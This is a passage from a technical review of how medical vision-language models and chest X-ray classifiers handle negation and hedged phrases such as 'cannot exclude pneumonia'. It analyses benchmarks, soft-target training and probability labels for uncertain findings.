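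| Findings suggesting pneumonia | No evidence of pneumonia | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.665 | 0.614 |
| Consistent with the diagnosis of pneumonia | There is no evidence of acute pneumonia | 0.839 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Findings consistent with pneumonia | No evidence of pneumonia | 0.838 | 0.782 | 0.672 | 0.640 |
| Findings consistent with pneumonia | There is no pneumonia | 0.847 | 0.724 | 0.679 | 0.586 |

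BioViL's AUC varied by 0.025 across the five prompt pairs and the baseline's by 0.121, which supports the claim that a better text encoder makes a model less sensitive to wording. The table provides less evidence about hedging. With the negative prompt held fixed, replacing "suggesting" with the firmer "consistent with" raised BioViL's AUC slightly in both comparisons but lowered the baseline's by more than 0.03 each time. Changing the negative prompt from "There is no evidence of acute pneumonia" to "No evidence of pneumonia" had a larger effect on the baseline, raising its AUC by 0.084. No prompt was as weak as "cannot exclude" or "may represent". Using "suggesting" in the positive prompt assumes that films described this way look like films with pneumonia, which is reasonable for ranking films, the only ability AUC measures.

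Other researchers mix firm and hedged prompts. Kumar and colleagues represented edema by averaging the embeddings of five sentences. Two were firm, such as "Moderate alveolar edema is present", and three were hedged, such as "Mild diffuse opacity likely represents pulmonary edema". They discarded three prompts that did badly on the training images, but kept all five for edema. Kumar and Marttinen's prompts for pneumonia include "Bronchopneumonia pattern suggestive of bacterial infection". In the example of the thousand films, averaging "pneumonia" with "cannot exclude pneumonia" would give a healthy film a score of about 0.22, between the separate prompts' scores of 0.09 and 0.42, if we ignore the rescaling of the averaged embedding.

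Windsor and colleagues avoided hedges in their prompts, which were "X remains visible" and "There is no evidence of X" for each finding X. But "remains" implies an earlier film, so an ideal model would associate the phrase with patients under observation, who may have more tubes and devices on their films than patients with a new pneumonia.

They also treated all "uncertain" cases in the test set as negative, describing them as cases where the report doesn't mention the condition. The CheXpert labeler they used marks uncertain and unmentioned findings separately, so it isn't clear how they handled real hedges. If they counted hedges as negative, they assumed that no hedged film showed the disease. In the thousand-film example, 60 diseased films would then count as healthy, and a model that read every film perfectly would have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and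 negative cases) of only 90%. Their best model's balanced accuracy for pneumonia was 57%, the lowest of 12 findings and not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Scoring hedges as negative could explain only a small part of the gap between 57% and a perfect score.

In building MS-CXR, their benchmark for locating a described finding in an image, Boecking and Usuyama removed phrases that expressed high uncertainty, such as "there is questionable right lower lobe opacity". This makes sense when someone has to draw a box around the finding, but it means the benchmark can't test whether a model understands such phrases.

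## Tests of whether contrastive models read "no" and "cannot exclude"

Researchers have often tested whether contrastive models understand "no", but apparently never whether they distinguish "cannot exclude pneumonia" from "pneumonia". Of the things that have been measured directly, negation is the most similar to hedging, because both use a few short words to change what a sentence claims about a finding without changing the finding's name.

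### Sentences as bags of words

A text encoder treats a sentence as a bag of words if the embedding depends on which words occur but not on how they are arranged. Such an encoder can't tell "pneumonia but no effusion" from "effusion but no pneumonia". It can still do well in contrastive training, because the other reports in a random batch usually contain different words. If an X-ray's report mentions a small left effusion and a pacemaker, and no other report in the batch mentions both, those words are enough to find the match. Word order helps only when the batch contains a similar report with the words arranged differently.

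Internet captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture, so CLIP had few examples from which to learn "no". Negation is much more common in radiology reports. In Lunguage, 94% of pneumothorax mentions are negated, so a model that ignored "no" would often confuse clear films with diseased ones. But many negations are stock phrases. Ko and Park, in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, counted 15,829 copies of "No acute cardiopulmonary process" among their 194,847 MIMIC-CXR training examples, about 8%. The next four most common reports are also negations. "Acute cardiopulmonary process" probably seldom appears without "no" in front of it, so an encoder can learn that the whole phrase goes with normal films without learning how "no" changes the meaning of other words.

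"Cannot exclude" is harder to read than "no", because "exclude" denies the finding, "cannot" reverses the denial, and the result is still not an assertion. Suppose an encoder gives every word a weight and adds the weights up, with higher totals for sentences that fit films with pneumonia. No single weight for "not" would work, because it would have to be negative for "pneumonia not seen" to score lower than "pneumonia seen", but positive for "pneumonia not excluded" to score higher than "pneumonia excluded".

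The encoder can get around this if the training reports hardly ever contain "excluded" without "not", because it can then treat "excluded" as the mark of a hedge and give it a positive weight. It would then get "pneumonia not excluded" about right but misread "pneumonia excluded" as a strong sign of disease. Real text encoders can combine words in more complicated ways than addition, but training may not make them do so.

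### Models that ignore "no"

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and similar models on photographs with four captions each, only one of them true. Most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the true caption 82% of the time when that caption named something in the picture, but 3% of the time when it named something absent. A model that ignores "not" would be expected to score this far below chance. Given a picture of a dog, it would prefer "This image does not include a dog" to "This image does not include a cat", because the dog is there.

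CLIP's embeddings of affirmative and negated captions overlapped, while a language model trained only on text kept them apart. A text encoder can therefore represent negation if its training requires it. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negation, instead gave the negated captions for different objects nearly identical embeddings. Larger contrastive models did no better. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in 20 models that answer questions about images.

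Fine-tuning CLIP on about 30 million captions that mention absent objects raised its accuracy on one test from 39.2% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning on the original captions lowered it to 34.7%.

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested two medical models on CheXpert images. Accuracy was 15.8% lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH when the options were "lung opacity" and "not lung opacity" than when they were "lung opacity" and "atelectasis". CONCH was built for microscope slides of tissue, so its result is weak evidence about radiology.

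Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, isolated the word "no" more carefully. With two radiologists, they described the absence of each finding without using the word, such as "normal heart size" for "no cardiomegaly". They wrote multiple-choice questions about 6,965 MIMIC-CXR studies in both wordings, and all seven medical models did worse with "no". This fits the bag-of-words explanation, since "no cardiomegaly" contains the word "cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size" does not. Abbasi and colleagues traced most of the processing of negation to the first four layers of CLIP's text encoder. Fine-tuning that concentrated on the layers most involved shrank the gap between the two wordings from 15.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

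The clearest evidence in radiology comes from *Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which scored positive and negative prompts separately on a large public set of chest X-rays. For the negative prompt, the AUC is the chance that an image without the disease matches "There is no [disease]" better than an image with the disease does.

| Model | AUC, "There is [disease]" | AUC, "There is no [disease]" | AUC, both prompts compared |
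|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.773 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.602 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.562 |

Kim and Lee call the results for negative prompts near chance, but KAD's result is much worse than chance. X-rays with the disease matched "There is no [disease]" better than X-rays without it about 76% of the time, so the negative prompt's scores indicated disease almost as well as the positive prompt's. CARZero still reached 0.773 when the two prompts' scores were compared with each other. A good score from a pair of prompts, the method CheXzero uses, therefore doesn't prove that a model handles "no" correctly.

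These three models differ from the plain two-encoder design, so the result may not fully apply to it. MedKLIP, for instance, learns from findings extracted from reports, so it may rarely have trained on phrases like "There is no".

Kim and Lee then fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions that required choosing between affirmative and negated sentences. CARZero's AUC for negative prompts rose from 0.429 to 0.836. Its AUC for positive prompts also rose slightly, though it fell from 0.923 to 0.896 on CheXpert. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss on positive prompts alone worsened performance on negative prompts. The models could evidently learn "no" when training penalized them for ignoring it.

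### Reports with one finding reversed

Ko and Park tested negation inside whole reports. Their benchmark, CXR-Align, starts from reports on abnormal X-rays in three collections: 2,323 from MIMIC-CXR, 937 from CheXpert and 953 from Open-I. A language model splits each report into single-finding sentences and deletes references to earlier images. CheXbert lists the findings present, and the procedure picks one at random. The language model then deletes every sentence about that finding to produce the "removed" version. For the "negated" version, the procedure also inserts a stock denial, such as "No pneumothorax is seen", at a random position.

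The model has to rate the original report as more similar to the X-ray than the altered report. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last three rows show Ko and Park's own models.

| Model | Negated, MIMIC-CXR | Negated, CheXpert | Negated, Open-I | Removed, MIMIC-CXR | Removed, CheXpert | Removed, Open-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 50.0 | 54.5 | 59.6 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
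| BioViL | 60.5 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| BioViL-T | 64.3 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 62.6 |
| CXR-CLIP | 78.3 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary contrastive training | 75.4 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 70.3 | 62.6 |
| With hard negatives | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| Full method | 96.5 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 80.1 | 75.3 | 73.8 |

A model that ignored "no" should reject the negated version less easily than the version with the finding removed, because the negated version still names the finding. CXR-CLIP rejected the negated version slightly more easily. Either the model responded to the negation to some degree, or an extra sentence in an odd place made the report look wrong.

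Hard negatives, deliberately similar but wrong texts, raised the score on negated reports to about 97%. Ko and Park suspect a shortcut. They made the training negatives by the same procedure as the test, so the model could have learned to spot an inserted denial without checking the X-ray. On the removed version, which has no inserted sentence, hard negatives alone lowered the score slightly in all three collections.

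The scores for individual findings also suggest a shortcut. The supplement to *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* reports that the model did best on denials of fractures and support devices and below average on denials of pneumothorax and effusion. Radiologists routinely deny a pneumothorax but would hardly ever write "No support devices is seen", so a denial of support devices is easier to recognise as fake.

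Another of Ko and Park's tests uses no inserted sentences. For each abnormal X-ray, the model must choose between "There is" and "There is no" for one finding that is present and one that is absent, and it succeeds only if both choices are right. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five existing models scored between 11.5% and 23.3%, and the full method reached 34.4%. BioViL classified 80% of the present findings as present, but also 67% of the absent ones. GLoRIA classified findings as present slightly more often when they were absent than when they were present.

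These models seem to detect that a film is abnormal without identifying which finding makes it so. Stock phrases could cause this mistake. If an encoder has learned "no" mainly from reports on normal films, it will match "There is no fracture" poorly to an abnormal film even when no bone is broken, because it associates "no" with the whole film being normal.

### Hard negatives and soft targets

Hard negatives cause a problem of their own. "No pneumothorax" is wrong for the X-ray whose report it replaces but true of most others in the batch, so it adds false negatives. Ko and Park's remedy is to let several texts share the role of correct answer. They compute the similarity S between every two reports in the batch and turn it into a soft target:

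$$y_{ij}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S_{ij}-\theta}{1-\theta} & \text{if } S_{ij}>\theta\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then rescale each image's targets to add up to 1. One set of targets uses the similarity of the text embeddings, with a threshold θ of 0.9, and another uses the similarity of the CheXbert labels, with a threshold of 0.8. For example, if one report has three findings and another has the same three plus a fourth, their label similarity is about 0.87 and the target is 0.33. An image's own report has a target of 1, so after rescaling the two reports get 75% and 25%. A batch of 64 contains on average about five copies of "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which now share the target equally.

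The table shows the effect on zero-shot classification AUC (×100) for pneumonia in the RSNA dataset and pneumothorax in the SIIM dataset.

| Training | RSNA | SIIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 81.2 | 74.3 |
| Hard negatives only | 82.0 | 74.1 |
| Soft targets only | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Hard negatives and soft targets | 86.4 | 85.6 |

Hard negatives alone made almost no difference. Added to soft targets, they raised the score by 2.0 points for pneumonia and 0.8 for pneumothorax. Most of the improvement therefore came from soft targets, which avoid penalizing correct matches, rather than from teaching the model negation. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* retrained the method with different encoders on 60,000 pairs and also found a large gain, with a peak AUC of 0.789, against 0.661 for ordinary training on whole reports. It didn't test soft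 targets and hard negatives separately.

Ko and Park also added 130,000 normal X-rays to the training data, all with the report "No active lung lesion". Before this, their model picked out the one normal report among 2,999 abnormal ones for only 3.1% of normal X-rays. Afterwards, it did so for more than 80%. But the normal report in the test was the same sentence, "No active lung lesion". The model had learned which X-rays go with that sentence, which doesn't require understanding "no".

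### One finding and 230 X-rays

In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) gave CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, 99 prompts that asserted or denied a pleural effusion and checked the ten X-rays it retrieved for each. When a prompt denied an effusion, the model often retrieved X-rays that showed one.

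They fine-tuned the text encoder on 230 X-rays, half with an effusion, and left the image encoder unchanged. Ordinary contrastive training raised accuracy on negated and mixed prompts by about 10%, even though roughly half of the other texts in each batch were also true of the image. Pairing every example with an X-ray and a prompt of the opposite kind raised accuracy on those prompts by nearly 15%. Both methods slightly lowered accuracy on positive prompts.

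Vu and Sheshappanavar also measured how much "no" contributed to the similarity score. Its share rose slightly, from 0.107 to 0.112 with ordinary training and to 0.127 with opposites. The test set had only 70 X-rays and a single finding, so the study provides some evidence that direct opposites help but can't establish how much.

### From "no" to hedges

If an encoder misses a word that reverses a sentence's meaning, it may well miss one that only weakens it. Learning a hedge also reduces the contrastive loss less than learning "no" does. It is therefore reasonable to expect hedges to be harder to learn than "no", but this is an inference.

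A model that fails on "no" won't necessarily fail on hedges. "No" occurs in nearly every report, while "suggestive" and "excluded" are rarer and may accompany particular kinds of image. A bag-of-words encoder could learn that "suggestive" goes with hazy films without representing how it modifies "pneumonia".

A model that handles "no" correctly may still misread hedges, and training on negation could make it misread them more often. The hard negatives and multiple-choice questions described here treat every finding as either present or absent. A model trained on them might learn to treat every negative word as a denial, and so read "cannot exclude pneumonia" as "no pneumonia".

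Some of the tools already treat uncertainty as negation. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (2020) compares pairs of report sentences using rules that count a sentence as negated if it mentions an uncertain finding. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* records uncertain findings on chest X-rays as absent when matching texts to images, so "possible pneumonia" counts as a correct description of X-rays without pneumonia. The supplement to Ko and Park's paper lists "rule out" among the forms of negation, although a doctor who orders an X-ray to "rule out pneumonia" is asking whether the patient has it.

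CheXbert, which supplies the labels for Ko and Park's soft targets, can mark a finding as uncertain, as with consolidation in Smit and colleagues' example, "could well reflect regions of consolidation". Ko and Park don't explain how they handled uncertain findings. If they counted them as absent, a report whose only finding is hedged would have the same labels as a normal report, and training would pull it towards normal films. Counting them as present would give "possible pneumonia" the same labels as "pneumonia". The full method also uses a graph of each report that marks findings as present, absent or uncertain, so the model gets some information about hedges, but Ko and Park didn't test what it learned from them.

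Abbasi and colleagues had annotations of diagnostic uncertainty for their training data and left out the uncertain cases. This is sensible for a study of negation, but a study of hedging would need those cases.

### An experiment that changes only the hedge

No published study appears to have tested a contrastive model with prompts that differ only in the hedge and compared the results with how certain radiologists were. Boecking and Usuyama came closest when they replaced "suggesting" with "consistent with" in their prompts, but they scored the prompts against yes-or-no labels. No one seems to have trained such models on sets of reports that differ only in hedging, either.

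A test could keep the same sentence and vary only the degree of certainty, from "Pneumonia is absent" through "unlikely", "not excluded", "possible" and "likely" to "definite". Wang and colleagues gave language models twelve such expressions, from "Impossible" to "Definitely", which could supply more steps. The test should also include "Pneumonia is excluded", to catch an encoder that treats "excluded" as a hedge even without "not". Pneumonia and pneumothorax would be good findings to compare, because radiologists hedge very often about pneumonia but seldom about pneumothorax.

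Ten radiologists, say, would read each X-ray without its report and estimate the probability of the finding. The researchers would sort the X-rays into five groups by the average estimate and measure how similar each group is to each prompt. They should compare one prompt across groups, since a real model may give some prompts higher similarities than others for every image. The likely patterns are easy to tell apart:

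| What the model has learned | "Absent" | "Not excluded" | "Definite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name of the finding | rises with the panel's estimate | rises | rises |
| Negative words always mean absence | falls | falls | rises |
| How radiologists use each phrase | falls | follows their usage | rises |

The researchers would need reports from the hospital that supplied the training data to find out how its radiologists use "not excluded". Suppose those radiologists write "possible pneumonia" on 5%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 5% of the films in five equal groups, or 16% overall. Dividing each group's rate by the overall rate gives ideal ratios of 0.31, 1.25, 1.88, 1.25 and 0.31, so similarity to "possible pneumonia" should peak in the middle group. If the radiologists use "not excluded" to mean "no", similarity to "not excluded" should fall steadily across the groups, but it would also do so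 in a model that treats every negative word as a denial. Testing "excluded" alone helps to separate these two explanations, because a model that has only learned to react to "not" would miss that "excluded" is a denial.

An average estimate of 50% from the panel may mean that all ten radiologists were unsure, or that five were certain of pneumonia and five were certain of its absence, so the researchers should analyse these two kinds of case separately. They should also give each group the same proportion of patients with earlier X-rays, because Sharma and colleagues found hedging in 63.8% of readings that referred to changes over time and 43.3% of those that didn't. A model could otherwise associate hedges with signs of long treatment, such as tubes, instead of with lungs that look ambiguous.

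Prompts can reveal what a model has learned about hedges, but measuring how hedges affect training requires training models on different texts. Researchers could prepare four versions of the reports for one set of X-rays: one with the original hedges, one with every hedged finding stated firmly as present, one with every such finding denied, and one with the hedges shuffled among mentions of the same finding. Rabaey and colleagues paid about $1 to have a language model extract the hedging phrases for each finding in Lunguage's 1,473 reports, which suggests a cost of roughly $155 for all of MIMIC-CXR. The same language model should rewrite all four versions, including the original, so that none contains telltale artificial sentences like those in CXR-Align.

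The shuffled version matters most because it keeps each phrase as common as before but breaks its link with the image. If a model trained on it does as well as one trained on the original hedges, the original model learned nothing useful about the images from the choice of hedge. If a model trained on the firm version ranks X-rays equally well but gives ambiguous ones much higher probabilities than the panel does, removing the hedges harmed calibration.

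## Turning hedges into probabilities for training

Researchers can use the report text to estimate the probability of a hedged finding before training, such as 0.3 for "cannot exclude pneumonia", so that the model doesn't have to learn from images how much doubt the phrase conveys. They have done this mainly with ordinary image classifiers, which can train on a soft label between 0 and 1 instead of the firm yes or no used in U-Ones and U-Zeros.

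### What a soft label teaches

For an image with soft label q, the cross-entropy loss L has the same form as it did earlier for a group of images with a share q of positive labels. Its slope at a prediction p is

$$ \frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope of the loss is negative when the predicted probability p is below the label q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. Training therefore keeps pushing the prediction towards certainty when the label is 1, but stops raising it at 70% when the label is 0.7.

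Images that look alike to the model get the same prediction even if their labels differ. Because the slope is linear in q, the best prediction for such a group is its average label. In the earlier example of 100 similar images, 20 reports assert atelectasis, 50 hedge, and 30 deny it or don't mention it. If every hedge gets the label 0.3, the model should predict 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 35%, compared with 20% under U-Zeros and 70% under U-Ones.

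If 0.3 is the wrong number, the model learns the mistake. Suppose the firm labels are correct, hedged reports make up a share P_u of the group, and a share b of the hedged patients have the disease. The prediction is then off by

$$P_u\,(q-b)$$

and more data doesn't reduce this error. A soft label beats both hard labels only if it is closer to b than 0 and 1 are. If 10% of patients with "cannot exclude pneumonia" have pneumonia, any label above 0.2 does worse than U-Zeros. A label of 0.5 may look like a neutral choice, but its error would be four times as large.

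A probability that is right on average for a phrase can still be wrong for individual images. In the example of the thousand films, 60 of the 200 films described with "cannot exclude pneumonia" show the disease, so 0.3 is the right average. A model trained with that label would predict 63% for a diseased film and 7% for a healthy one, even though the disease is always visible in this example. If each hedged film were labeled with its true diagnosis instead, the predictions would be 84% and 1.5%. The soft label pulls the predictions towards the middle because it gives diseased and healthy hedged films the same value.

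### One range for every hedge

Early soft labels didn't depend on the report's wording. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, replaced each uncertain CheXpert label with a random number, between 0.55 and 0.85 in one version and between 0 and 0.3 in the other. Since the model learns the average label, these amount to fixed labels of 0.70 and 0.15 with added noise.

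On the 200 CheXpert validation studies, the higher range raised the mean AUC from 0.860 under U-Ones to 0.874, and the lower range raised it from 0.858 under U-Zeros to 0.871. Models trained with two very different probabilities for the same hedges ranked the images about equally well, so AUC is a poor guide to which probability is right. Pham and colleagues chose the ranges by trial and concede that they are "not clearly justified". Giacomello, Lanzi and colleagues (2021), in *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, also used random labels, all above 0.5.

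Olatunji and Yao (2019), in *Learning to estimate label uncertainty for automatic radiology report parsing*, tried to learn the uncertainty from the reports. A rule-based program labeled about 900,000 reports as normal or abnormal, and a neural network learned to reproduce those labels sentence by sentence. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which Olatunji and Yao propose using as a soft label, though they didn't train an image model on it.

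The weakness of this approach is that the network estimates the label the rules would assign. If the rules mark every sentence with "may represent" as abnormal, a well-trained network will give those sentences a high probability of abnormality, however doubtful the radiologist was. Its output stays near 0.5 mainly where the rules are inconsistent or the wording is rare.

### Ranking the phrases

Rabaey and colleagues gave each hedged finding in Lunguage its own probability and called the result Lunguage++. Their method starts with a vocabulary of 42 hedging phrases, each of which a language model picked out at least ten times from Lunguage's 2,066 tentative findings. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215). "Cannot be excluded" was fifth (71).

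Four language models (Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and the medical model MedGemma) then compared the phrases in pairs. In each comparison, a model was given two sentences from real reports, one for each phrase, with the finding's name hidden, and chose the sentence that expressed more certainty that the finding was present. Each model compared each of the 861 possible pairs ten times, for a total of 34,440 judgements.

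Rabaey and colleagues turned the judgements into scores with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of competitive games. Every phrase starts at 25 with a wide margin of uncertainty. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, when two new players meet, the winner moves to about 29 and the loser to about 21. Later results change the scores less, unless they are surprising. The final score depends on the order of the matches, so Rabaey and colleagues averaged the scores over ten random orders. "Most likely" scored highest, at 43.44, and "less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07.

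To convert scores into probabilities, two radiologists read ten sentences with each of these two phrases and estimated the chance that the finding was present. Their averages were 0.839 for "most likely" and 0.170 for "less likely". A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, passes through both points:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.089\,(\mu-24.89)}}$$

where μ is the TrueSkill score.

One example sentence in the paper describes a patch in the left lung that "may reflect asymmetric pulmonary edema or an infectious process, less likely atelectasis". The hedges for edema are "may" and "or", while the hedge for atelectasis is "less likely", so the sentence goes through the procedure once for each finding, with that finding's name hidden.

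For atelectasis, the sentence starts with a score of 25, and the models compare it with a random sentence containing a phrase with a similar score. If they rate the other sentence as more certain, the score falls and the next comparison uses a lower-scoring phrase. All four models judge each of the first ten rounds, and one chosen at random judges each later round. The comparisons end when the sentence's rank has stayed the same for ten rounds, or after 100 rounds. If the score settled at 9 for atelectasis and 27 for edema (both invented), the formula would give probabilities of 20% and 55%, whereas the CheXpert labeler would mark both as "uncertain".

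The average probability over all 2,066 findings was 0.459. It was higher for atelectasis (0.536) than for consolidation (0.447) or pneumonia (0.423). Irvin and colleagues suspected a difference in the same direction, with hedged atelectasis closer to a yes than hedged consolidation, but the gap of about 0.09 is small compared with the difference between labeling a hedge 1 and labeling it 0. With these probabilities as labels for hedged mentions, the average label over all 439 pneumonia mentions in Lunguage would be 28%, compared with 7% if every hedge counted as no and 56% if every hedge counted as yes.

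### Why rank rather than rate

Doctors assign widely different probabilities to the same phrase, partly because they use the scale differently. One may take "possible" to mean 30% and "likely" to mean 60%, while another says 50% and 80%. Both rank "likely" above "possible", and comparing the phrases requires only that ranking.

Two radiologists, an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners compared 50 random pairs of phrases. On average they agreed with the ranking on 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 66% for one general practitioner to 86% for the internist. Many of the pairs were probably easy, since two phrases drawn at random from 42 are on average about 14 places apart.

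Rabaey and colleagues also report a Fleiss kappa (a kappa for more than two raters) of 0.72 for the six experts. This is far above the values in surveys where doctors placed phrases on a scale, but choosing between two options is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.860 for the four language models, which looks like raw agreement mislabeled as kappa. The models' average agreement was about 86%, and with two options, that level of agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.73.

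If the experts' 0.72 is a real kappa, they agreed with each other on at least 86% of pairs, which is more often than they agreed with the ranking. If it is raw agreement, their kappa was at most 0.44, and they agreed with the ranking more often than with each other. The ranking is clearly better than chance in both cases, but it represents the average expert better than another expert would only if 0.72 is raw agreement.

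Ranking also doesn't remove the need for ratings, because the whole scale depends on two radiologists' estimates for two phrases. If those estimates were 0.10 and 0.90 instead of 0.170 and 0.839, the invented atelectasis score of 9 would give 12% instead of 20%, even though the ranking would stay the same.

Another weakness is that the distances between TrueSkill scores reflect how consistently judges rank one phrase above another, not how far apart the phrases are in probability. If "very likely" meant 82% and "likely" 80%, judges would still rank "very likely" higher almost every time, and the scores would move well apart. The sigmoid would then turn a difference of two percentage points into a much larger one. Asking radiologists to assign probabilities to a few phrases from the middle of the ranking would show whether this happens.

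### Findings that the report leaves out

Soft labels for hedged findings don't help with findings the report never mentions, such as the enlarged heart that "congestive heart failure" implies.

Rabaey and colleagues try to restore such findings with diagnostic pathways, diagrams that link a diagnosis to the findings it normally involves. A radiologist and an AI researcher drafted them for 14 diagnoses, and another radiologist and an oncologist revised them. A pathway includes a finding if experts expect it in more than 80% of patients with the diagnosis. In one pathway, congestive heart failure leads to cardiomegaly and pulmonary edema, edema leads to consolidation, and consolidation leads to opacity (a pale area on the film). Some pathways depend on the patient's position. Fluid around the lungs blunts the lower corner of the lung when the patient stands, but tends to appear as a diffuse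 haze when the patient lies down.

The program follows the pathways only from findings that are present, because "no pneumonia" doesn't imply "no opacity". It found a pathway for 2,639 of Lunguage's 14,049 findings and added 4,761 findings, an increase of about a third. About 3.2% of the entries in the expanded dataset conflicted with the report or with each other. The report's statement always takes precedence over an added one.

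The program gives each added finding the same probability as the diagnosis it came from, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. That probability can be too high or too low. If each link in the chain from heart failure to edema to consolidation to opacity held exactly 80% of the time, and opacity had no other cause, only 51% of patients with heart failure would have an opacity, but the program would still add it as definite. When a radiologist writes only "possible pneumonia", an opacity is usually plainly visible and the doubt is about its cause. If the diagnosis gets 0.4, the opacity does too, although it should be close to 1.

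The pathways also can't restore a finding unless the report mentions a diagnosis that implies it. Rabaey and colleagues suggest training image classifiers on Lunguage++, but haven't tested whether its probabilities or added findings improve a classifier.

### Certainty scores in an image classifier

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on graded certainty in *Rep-GLS*. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) first described the method in August 2025 in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, where they called the classifier LU-ViT. The details and results below are from the August version.

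The data are about 340,000 MIMIC-CXR images with labels from CAD-Chest, a dataset that records how certain the report was about each disease. Zhang, Gu and colleagues convert the wording into a score u from −3 (definitely absent) through 0 (ambiguous) to 3 (definitely present), and turn the score into a smoothing rate r:

$$r=1-0.417\,|u|$$

The rate determines how far the label y moves towards an even split between yes and no:

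$$y_r=(1-r)\,y+\frac{r}{2}$$

Here y is 1 for positive scores and 0 for negative ones. This is generalized label smoothing, from *To Smooth or Not?* (2021). Ordinary smoothing uses rates from 0 to 1, while the generalized version also allows negative rates, which push the label below 0 or above 1.

| Score u | Smoothing rate r | Label for "disease present" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
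| 1 | 0.583 | 0.709 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.583 | 0.292 |
| −2 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| −3 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

Together, the two formulas give a label of 0.5 + 0.2085u. The seven levels are equally spaced, and no rating or diagnosis determines the spacing. Zhang, Gu and colleagues required only that level 3 have a negative rate and level 2 a positive one. They tried three slopes and kept the one that did best on the validation set.

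A label of 1.125 can't be a probability, and the loss for it has no minimum, because the slope (p − 1.125)/(p(1 − p)) is negative for every p below 1. What the model learns again depends on the average label over similar images. If all their reports are firm and a share s of them assert the disease, the average is

$$1.25\,s-0.125$$

At s = 80% the model should predict 87.5%, and at 90% or more training pushes it towards complete certainty. This correction is right if one firm label in ten is flipped at random, noise that negative rates can counteract. If the firm labels are more accurate than that, the method makes the model overconfident. In the Bangkok study of appendicitis, firm reports were wrong for about 1% of negative and 5% of positive cases, although chest X-ray reports may well be less reliable.

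LU-ViT had a higher AUC than all nine baselines for 13 of 14 findings and was a close second for nodules. Its mean AUC (×100) was 84.2, compared with 82.8 for the best baseline, Anatomy-XNet. The table compares its gains with how often radiologists hedge about each finding in Lunguage.

| Finding | Hedged share in Lunguage | LU-ViT | Best baseline for the finding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 48.7% | 77.90 | 75.81 | 2.09 |
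| Atelectasis | 37.8% | 84.62 | 83.79 | 0.83 |
| Pulmonary edema | 16.5% | 91.60 | 90.63 | 0.97 |
| Consolidation | 15.9% | 86.72 | 85.93 | 0.79 |
| Pleural effusion | 13.8% | 94.21 | 93.40 | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.2% | 83.94 | 83.17 | 0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.2% | 90.92 | 90.87 | 0.05 |

The finding with the most hedges gained the most and the one with the fewest gained the least, as one would expect if the certainty scores helped. But the gains hardly vary between these extremes, and scoliosis (1.73) and hernia (1.27) also gained a lot, although reports probably don't hedge much about scoliosis. Other parts of the system, including a module that links related diseases, may explain some of the improvement.

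The baselines are also a weak comparison, because several were built for other jobs, such as outlining organs, reconstructing images or classifying microscope slides. In the paper's breakdown, the new loss contributed more than any other component, but the paper doesn't compare it with U-Ones, U-Zeros or a single soft label for all hedges on the same network, so it can't show that seven levels are better than one. Although the paper's goal is to train a calibrated classifier, it reports only AUC, which wouldn't reveal the overconfidence that negative rates can cause.

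### How sure a report sounds

Both systems measure how sure a sentence sounds, but training a calibrated classifier requires labels that reflect how often the finding is present. The models and radiologists that set the Lunguage++ scale judged sentences without seeing images or diagnoses. If "likely pneumonia" sounds like 75% but only half of those patients have pneumonia, a classifier trained on 0.75 will reproduce the radiologists' overconfidence.

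The gap probably differs between findings, as it did for infection and atelectasis in Wang and colleagues' study. Lunguage++ can't correct for this because it hides the finding's name during the comparisons. Hiding the name makes the ranking a cleaner measure of language, but it also gives "likely pneumonia" and "likely atelectasis" about the same probability in similar sentences.

A single scale also hides differences between writers. In the earlier example of two radiologists, where 10% of A's hedged films and 50% of B's show pneumonia, a label of 0.3 matches the combined rate but is too high for A's films and too low for B's. If B's films come from intensive care and look different from A's, the classifier could have learned a separate rate for each ward, but the shared label trains it to predict 0.3 for both.

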